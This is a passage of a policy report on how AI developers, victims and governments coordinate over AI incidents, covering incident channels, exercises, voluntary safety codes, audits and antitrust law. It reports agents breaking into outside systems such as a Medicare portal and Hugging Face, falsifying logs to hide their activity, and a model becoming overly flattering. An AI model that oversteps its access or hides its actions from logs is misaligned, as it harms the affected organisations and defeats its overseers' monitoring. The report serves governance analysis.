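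Afterwards, the two sides should write a joint account, because the developer has the record of the agent's actions and the recipient has the logs of the systems the agent reached. Parnes advises recipients to keep their logs out of the agent's reach and to treat the agent's own account as a claim. The Hugging Face breach supports this advice, since the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Rerunning the agent may not settle a disagreement, because it can behave differently under similar conditions. Eurasia Review proposes a common format covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

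The public record shows developers using parts of this arrangement. OpenAI's documentation says its commercial ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which shows that the method works but not that the company also signs requests during tests. OpenAI has also promised Singapore that it will notify those affected. The October 2026 practices recommend lists of permitted connections, channels for outside reports, drills and ways to stop agents quickly, but their publication does not show that anyone follows them. It is unclear whether any developers have agreed on a way to ask one another who operates a given agent.

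### Hotlines and joint exercises

Some of these ideas are older than the incidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write the paper. Participants wanted to prevent AI from causing conflict between states through accident or misunderstanding. They proposed hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises and joint red teaming, in which experts from several organisations probe a model for dangerous behaviour. They also proposed publishing documentation about models, marking AI-generated content and sharing test data.

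A hotline would let one government ask another whether a person or a machine had caused an alarming event, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Researchers cited by Shoker and colleagues suggest that the Chinese military may believe transparency puts it at a disadvantage, or that officials may fear being blamed for a mistake or bringing bad news to their superiors. Company staff could have similar fears about confirming that a stray agent is theirs.

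Workshop participants saw joint exercises as one way to build the shared understanding that a hotline depends on. Rival states could learn each other's emergency procedures and discuss scenarios that one side had not considered. Shoker and colleagues suggest adding AI models to Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022.

Versions of several of the workshop's proposals have since appeared. CISA held AI exercises in 2024, Frontier Model Forum members signed their sharing agreement in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year. The United States and China announced an incident channel in 2026. These steps may owe little to the workshop, which was one of many calls for cooperation. The workshop left open what counts as an incident and who would run and pay for a body that collects reports, and both questions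 are still unsettled. It also left out cyber risks because other forums were working on them, so it did not address the main problem of 2026, an agent breaking into another organisation's computers.

### What exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented event. CISA ran two on AI in 2024 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other agencies. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through an attack on an AI system. The second, in September at Scale AI's offices in San Francisco, had about 150 participants, including some from foreign governments.

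CISA drew on both for the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily report about an AI security incident and what CISA will do with the information. It gives companies a contact point and a common checklist, but it was written mainly for attacks on AI. According to slides by Raunak and Cihon, its definition of an incident covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that the AI enables or creates, and to the information they hold. The Medicare portal case appears to fall outside this definition, because an AI agent attacked an ordinary website. Raunak and Cihon proposed separate guidance for harm that an AI system causes.

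Cyber Storm IX, which CISA ran in April 2024, was much larger. Over three days, it involved more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations, including 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies and 11 partner nations. Participants worked from their usual offices and followed their own procedures, while a control team in Virginia directed events. In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly targeting the food and agriculture sector. Simulated news and social media added public pressure.

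CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) found that established relationships were key to coordination. People who already knew their counterparts contacted them sooner and shared information more readily. State officials preferred to deal with CISA staff they knew in regional offices, and participants said a personal acknowledgement would encourage faster and more detailed reports. Participants also recommended a "break glass" list of emergency contacts inside and outside each organisation. Many cloud customers were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see of their data and software during an incident. An organisation hit by a stray agent should therefore not count on its cloud provider to identify the agent.

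The finding on relationships is plausible, but it rests on observation, questionnaires and discussions afterwards. CISA's report does not compare response times between teams that knew each other and those that did not, and well-connected participants may just have been better prepared. A personal contact helps only if the victim knows which company to call. The scenario involved human attackers, so it did not test whether a developer could recognise its own agent.

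In May 2026, NIST held a one-day workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its talks, panel and hour-long group discussions collected opinions about incident response but did not test anyone's performance. Speakers came from Google, Amazon Web Services, the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, among others. The programme also lists a representative of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months after the workshop, on a panel about who is responsible for responding when AI agents are involved.

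NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, which it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants wanted better ways to trace an agent's actions across several services, tighter control of the accounts agents use, and contracts that say who must notify whom. According to MeriTalk, they also warned that agents may act faster than people can respond. A telephone contact may then be too slow to prevent damage but can still help people work out what happened. Participants also said that keeping full records of prompts and outputs for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them.

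NIST plans a "community of interest" to exchange lessons and identify gaps, possibly through further workshops and tabletop exercises. Task Group 8, a separate group of organisations that build or evaluate highly capable agents, will discuss how to monitor and contain those agents. Its members had already commented on the October practices. Neither plan has a deadline. The community could let developers and likely victims meet before an incident, but only if organisations such as hospitals and local councils join.

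Some useful exercises need little preparation. At the workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Such a session can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch a system off. Measuring readiness takes more preparation. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* argues that partners should agree beforehand on what counts as success, then record how long each decision took and whether the evidence reached someone who could act on it. A good test for AI developers would be to send them an unannounced query about one of their own agents and record how long they take to find and stop it.

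Even a well-run drill gives the players information that real participants may lack, because the organisers know that an incident has occurred and whose agent caused it. In a real case, the developer may not have looked for an incident, or may have reasons not to admit what it finds. A quick answer in a drill therefore shows that a company can respond, but doesn't show that it will when the answer could lead to a lawsuit.

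### The US–China incident channel

A Chinese hospital that finds an American agent in its systems may have no contact at the company that built it. An emergency channel between the US and Chinese governments could help, but it has been slow to develop. The two countries discussed one at high-level talks near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. In November 2024, the countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, they discussed reviving the emergency channel after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

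On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both sides, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange is due "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to the State Council.

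Neither statement defines an incident. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House document also does not say which agencies will run the channel or how it will work. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

In November, Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

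Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal, had it happened to a Chinese site, would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

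The channel does not itself require developers to report. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on when to tell each other. Until the United States has such a system, it can pass on only what companies volunteer or its agencies discover.

Developers could still benefit from the channel, particularly when they have no direct contact in the other country. But suppose the Chinese hospital reports the agent to its own government, which asks Washington, which asks the developer, and the answer returns by the same route. If each of the six messages takes four hours, the hospital waits a full day, which is far too long if the agent is still active. A direct contact would be faster, and the governments could step in if it failed or if the two sides disagreed about what had happened.

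When a report passes through two governments, both also learn something about the agent's abilities. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government could also falsely describe a deliberate intrusion as a test that got out of hand. Signed traffic and a developer's own logs would make such a claim easier to check, if the developer's government allowed it to share them.

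## General codes of conduct and audits of whether companies kept them

Frontier developers have also signed general codes of conduct that cover topics from watermarks to biological weapons. Each code has only a sentence or two about telling others of risks, and those sentences are vaguer than the schemes described so far. But some of the codes are several years old, so outsiders have had time to check what the companies did after signing.

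The table compares the four main codes. None of them asks a developer to give notice of a training run.

| | White House commitments | G7 code | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | Any that choose to take part | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Addressed to | US government | G7 governments | The summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea | US government |
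| Deadline | None | April 2025 for the first reports | February 2025 for a safety framework | None at signing; dates added in December |
| What outsiders can check | Reports on new public models | Answers to a questionnaire | The published framework | Only what the companies choose to publish |
| Stated penalty | None | None | None | None |

### The codes of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden administration. The promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, cover testing, security, watermarks and research. In the second, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

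A company that promises to work toward something can do so indefinitely without breaking its word. The only definite act in this promise is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. Members "can" use the forum to exchange news of advances in capability and of emerging threats, but they don't have to. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI completed the part that anyone could check five days after the announcement, when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members took another 20 months to sign an agreement on sharing information.

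The companies also promised to publish a report, including safety test results, on each significant new model they released. This promise covers only public releases, so a developer could train a model, use it internally for months and have agents break out of a test without having to publish a report.

Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the promises changed within two months. The July text applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some overall measure and a trailing company's best scores 60. If the trailing company releases a model that scores 75, the September wording covers it but the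 July wording does not. Neither covers a new model that scores 55, even if the company gives it tools that make it more dangerous than the model that scored 60.

The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not name anyone to check compliance or receive complaints, and it sets out no consequences for breaking the promises.

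The G7 governments published their own code in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The fourth is to work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. Unlike the White House text, the code explicitly mentions incidents, but it sets no threshold or deadline for reporting them.

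The G7 code had no signatories at first, so nobody could say which companies had accepted it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, partly solved this in February 2025 with a reporting framework. Participating organisations answer a questionnaire that covers how they manage incidents, among other topics, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations replied in the first round. Because they all answer the same questions, readers can see which companies describe a procedure for reporting incidents and which answer vaguely. But the organisations write their own answers, and the framework includes no process for checking them against what the companies do.

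### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. The signatories included developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American ones, a wider group than the Frontier Model Forum's members.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The Seoul text repeats the promise "to work toward information sharing". Companies are also expected to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details that they cannot safely publish.

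The signatories committed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". A developer that did this would have most of the information needed to give notice of an upcoming run, but the text contains no commitment to give that notice. A company may also withhold commercially sensitive information from the public if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit, and the company itself decides whether that is the case.

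### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence appeared on 29 September 2026, after the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia and SpaceXAI were not on its 2026 member list, so no existing body has the same membership as the accord.

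The one-page document describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems.

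The first layer covers training as well as released models, so the Accord suits the incidents of that summer better than the 2023 commitments do. But all the reporting it describes goes up within the company. In the earlier example of an agent that filed 12 false applications on a town's permit website, the internal team could find the fault, the auditor could confirm the repair, and the board committee could read about both. The company would then have met its commitments without telling the town.

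The Accord comes closest to promising information sharing in its commitment to hold meetings and set common "standards and best practices" for safety, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Competition law determines how far competitors may agree on such standards. In mid-October, the leaders of the White House task force warned the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", Stan reported, although none of the Accord's four layers dealt with notification.

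The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The Accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, which gives the signatories some reason to show that they can manage without legislation.

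At first the Accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the task force met representatives of the six companies and settled several dates, according to Reuters.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering technical systems unexpectedly |
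| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord |

Some of these commitments are worded more firmly than others. In the White House statement, the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year, and that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. If that is right, at least two signatories may be dealing with the government through an industry body they do not belong to.

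Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), thought the meeting gave the agreement more weight. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has acted. But Faisal points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to cover. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, then wait until spring to agree on the scope of the work. The companies also have not promised to publish the auditors' findings.

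### What experts said they supported

The signatories' caution about notifying one another resembles what experts said before any of these codes existed. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed people from AI developers, universities, think tanks and other organisations between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The researchers worked with GovAI, the research organisation behind the later brief on incident reporting. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 responded (55.4%).

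Respondents rated 50 statements about what leading developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average over all the statements was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9. Support for giving notice was much weaker:

- Notifying other developers before deploying a powerful model scored 0.4, the lowest of the 50.
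- Notifying a government body before deployment scored 0.9.
- Notifying the parties a model might harm also scored 0.9.

Few respondents opposed telling other developers. About 42% agreed, 13% disagreed, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 16% did not know. These percentages are consistent with 38 people answering the question, of whom 16 agreed and 5 disagreed. Based on the race models, one reason for hesitating may be that a developer could hurry if it learns a rival is about to release a strong model. Respondents may also have wondered what the recipient of such a notice should do with it.

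Disclosing problems had more support. Nobody disagreed with a statement that companies should share security information with one another. The statement on reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so its average was between 0.9 and 1.8. Later codes and agreements follow the same pattern. Their terms for sharing information about threats and incidents became increasingly specific, but they have no terms for announcing what a company is about to do.

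The survey records the opinions of people whom Schuett and colleagues chose for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the sample probably favoured safety measures more than the industry as a whole did. Respondents from AI developers were more supportive overall (1.54) than academics (1.16), but they answered anonymously and for themselves. Their agreement that companies should report accidents does not commit their employers to doing so. The questions about notice concerned deployment, so the answers are only indirect evidence about notice of training runs.

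### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 commitments in the most detail. They turned each of the eight promises into a rubric of specific items and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The sixteenth, Apple, signed in July 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half.

The weakest area was the security of unreleased model weights. Companies averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

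Eleven large technology companies are unlikely to do nothing to protect their most valuable files. A score of zero means that outsiders found no evidence that a company kept the promise. Companies that make the promise agree to limit access to the weights, store them securely and run a programme against insider threats. They do not agree to describe these measures publicly, and they might reasonably think that doing so would help a thief. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, and that outsiders should be able to verify these disclosures.

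The promise to share information is similarly hard to audit. The Frontier Model Forum's channel is confidential, so an auditor who relies on public documents can credit a company for belonging to the Forum but not for the warnings the company sends through it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, grades developers on their general safety practices, regardless of which commitments they have signed. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies.

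| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

Since the previous edition, the overall grades of four companies had fallen and only Meta's had risen. The three leading companies each scored highest in information sharing, but that category consists of ten indicators, so a good grade in it does not necessarily mean that a company reports incidents well.

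The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. This is probably both because careful companies are more willing to answer questions and because answering gives reviewers more to credit. The second effect explains little of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but it could easily explain why Z.ai (0.88) ranks above Alibaba (0.87).

In the late 2025 edition, the institute examined incident reporting more closely, using an indicator on serious incidents and notices to government. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The law required three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) to report some incidents to the authorities, but this duty covered unlawful content and its misuse, not agents that break into other people's systems.

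Two of the American companies had made narrower promises to inform governments. Anthropic stated in its policy that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level provided. Google wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help make frontier AI safer.

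Anthropic promised to notify the government under a definite condition, and the public could see that this condition was met when the company put Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level in May 2025. The notice itself could remain private, so outsiders could check that Anthropic owed the government a notice but not that it sent one. Under Google's wording, the company decides whether the risk is material and whether sharing would help, and even then it only has to aim to share.

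Surveys can bring out practices that do not appear in public documents, although the answers are the companies' own accounts. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai reported a live emergency drill within the past year, a named incident commander and a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies. OpenAI described formal plans for AI safety incidents and said it had used its ability to withdraw a model worldwide when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

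An audit based on public evidence can also be too generous. The July 2026 index gave OpenAI a B− for information sharing after one of its agents had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. The reviewers could not have known about the break-in because OpenAI had not yet found it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models behave in use.

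### Reviews of the Seoul pledges

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because they required a document by a certain date. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just produced frameworks, Google DeepMind had revised its own, and OpenAI had published a progress update. METR, which tracks these documents, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Most signatories therefore kept the commitment, but a substantial minority did not.

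Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the pledge, so it did not prompt all 12. xAI met the February deadline with only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six, with no apparent consequence.

A published framework can also leave out a great deal. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capability level at which they would pause, although those thresholds were central to the Seoul promise. The criteria are demanding, and a framework could satisfy the Seoul text and still score badly on them.

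Google, which signed the Seoul commitments, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating the commitments, *Time* reported. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments do not specify how soon after a release a company must publish its results, and no body exists to rule on the question, so the dispute went no further.

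### How Anthropic's pause pledge lapsed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic unilaterally promised from 2023 to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what those models required. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new terms, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

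Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved harder to interpret than it had expected, and that governments had been slow to set common rules. It replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

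This explanation suits a company that wants to keep selling models, but the logic is sound. Askell and colleagues list, as one condition for cooperation, that a company loses little if it cooperates alone, and a company that pauses alone loses a lot. The repeated game described earlier depends on partners who stop cooperating when someone cheats. Anthropic made its pledge without partners, so it could not punish rivals for continuing to train, and they could not punish it for changing its mind. Tying a pause to the size of the lead also resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that can see its rivals' progress takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

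The new condition, that Anthropic has a significant lead, is harder for outsiders to check. They could at least try to judge whether its safeguards met its published standard. To judge its lead, they would also need to know what its rivals are training, which developers do not disclose to one another or the public. Notice of training runs would therefore make such a conditional pledge easier for outsiders to verify and for the company to apply.

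It is doubtful whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds, and that promise has no exception for a company that lacks a lead over its competitors. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them.

Wildeford gives the older example of Google, which promised in 2018, after protests by employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a difficult geopolitical situation. He argues that companies can leave a voluntary commitment at any time, for any reason, with few consequences unless governments and the public are watching. He also sees some value in that freedom, because a voluntary rule lets companies find out whether a practice works before anyone makes it compulsory.

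Conduct can continue after the pledge behind it lapses. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February, then announced in November that it was delaying its next pre-training run. An auditor who scored only written commitments would have lowered the company's score in February and had no reason to raise it after the delay.

### Which promises companies keep

The record suggests that companies more often keep a promise when it names a single act they can complete without their rivals. Within a week of the White House commitments, four of the seven signatories had founded a forum. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, many of them close to the deadline. By contrast, six companies took until March 2025 to agree on terms for sharing information, which the 2023 text had only asked them to work toward. The one clear promise to stop work even at a competitive disadvantage lasted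 less than three years.

A fixed date also seems to help. The burst of frameworks just before the Paris summit is hard to explain otherwise, since nothing about the technology made that week a natural time to publish. But a date mostly affects when a company acts. The frameworks' low scores suggest that companies met the deadline without putting much into the parts that would constrain them, and xAI missed a date it had set for itself.

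These patterns cannot establish that better wording improves compliance. There are only four codes, and largely the same companies signed them. Promises with a clear deliverable also tend to be easy to keep, so companies might keep them just as often if the wording were loose. Drafters may use phrases such as "work toward" and "as appropriate" for things that companies have already said they will not do. Even if companies kept promises to publish and promises to communicate privately equally often, audits would show better compliance with promises to publish, because a reviewer can give credit for a published document but not for a private telephone call.

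The Accord's milestones allow a slightly fairer comparison, because the same six companies accepted several of them on the same day, but with wording that differs between milestones. If all six have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 but some of the board committees have not met, the difference between "committed to" and "will aim to" may have mattered. This would still be weak evidence, because arranging a board meeting and writing a technical standard are different tasks. Outsiders will also learn the result only if the companies or the White House announce it.

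## Antitrust, liability and confidentiality law

Lawyers may advise a developer to say little even when it wants to keep a promise to share information. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, a frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, and a company that sells shares has to consider investors before it discloses anything. American law matters most because the largest frontier developers are American.

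### How a slowdown can restrict output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed not to begin any training run above 10²⁷ operations before July, a legal challenge to that agreement would go through roughly four steps.

1. The plaintiff must show that there was an agreement. A company may slow down alone, and rivals that do the same after watching it have not necessarily agreed to anything, though a court can infer an agreement from circumstances such as private meetings.
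2. The agreement must limit competition. Developers compete partly on how good their next model is and how soon it arrives. Holland & Knight therefore warn that a court could treat a pacing pact as a restriction on output, which covers the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity.
3. The court chooses a test. It condemns a "naked" restriction, one that serves only to limit competition, without examining its effects. Lawyers call this per se illegality. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harm.
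4. If the rule of reason applies, the developers can defend the pact by showing such benefits. If the pact is illegal per se, they cannot.

A safety argument may not help much even at the fourth step. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that banned its members from bidding against one another on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable, and the Court left that judgement to Congress. The usual argument for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since it holds that competitive pressure makes developers cut corners.

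The developers' best defense is probably the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that a restriction that forms part of a legitimate collaboration can avoid automatic condemnation. If three developers jointly built a more secure test environment and agreed not to run hacking agents in the old one until it was ready, the restriction would be narrow and tied to a joint project, unlike a general ban on large runs until July.

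Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, and that such agreements increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position hard to defend by calling for the slowdown itself, when they could have presented joint safety protocols as the goal and slower releases as a side effect.

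Safety agreements can also break antitrust law by limiting how far companies may exceed a standard. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Developers that set a common minimum for safeguards should therefore leave each company free to exceed it.

### A vulnerability, a notice and a delay

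Exchanging information can create antitrust risk even if no company promises to slow down. If a few large competitors know one another's plans, they can all hold back without discussing it. Courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason and consider whether the information is about the future, how detailed it is and how few companies are in the market. Frontier AI has few developers, which increases the risk.

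In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents that statement as a useful model for sharing flaws in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. It describes discussions of capabilities, release timing and training investment as carrying more antitrust risk.

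| | Sharing a vulnerability | Giving notice of a planned run | Agreeing to delay a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn or promise | How a safeguard failed and how to repair it | When a stronger product may arrive | Not to compete for a time |
| Likely test | Rule of reason, with a good defence | Rule of reason, with a weaker defence | Possibly per se illegality |
| What raises the risk | Adding scores or release plans | Private, detailed notices followed by matching delays | A general limit with no joint safety project |
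| What lowers it | Sharing only technical details | Telling a government or neutral body instead of rivals | Each company deciding alone, or a law requiring the delay |

The middle case depends heavily on what the developers do after the notice. If one developer privately tells another that its run will begin in March, and the other then moves its own run from February to April, a plaintiff will argue that the notice was one side of an agreement. A notice that gives only the timing and a contact number for reporting stray agents has an obvious safety purpose, and is easier to defend than one that describes the model.

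The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to joint research, testing and production, including the exchange of research findings within a joint venture. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses plus costs, not the triple damages that antitrust law normally allows. The government then publishes the venture's membership and general aims.

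A joint project to test for sandbox escapes could fit the Act well. Notices of planned training runs would fit only as far as the project needed them, for example to schedule tests. A pact to delay training would fall largely outside the Act, which excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's confidential information.

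Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, asked the public for ideas on a replacement in February 2026, and had not issued one by July. The old guidelines described safety zones in which companies could expect the agencies to leave them alone.

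### Whether developers need a waiver

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join talks among developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared safety work among AI developers to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

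The two companies were mostly discussing different activities. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says Amodei's waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane's comparison with aviation works for incident reports and common test methods, but not for joint limits, because airlines do not use their safety programmes to agree on when to buy new aircraft. OpenAI is probably right about exchanging lessons, and Amodei is probably right about setting joint limits.

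Antitrust officials mostly accept this division. Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's former antitrust chief, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the current chief, invited developers to bring him concrete concerns. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was less welcoming, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

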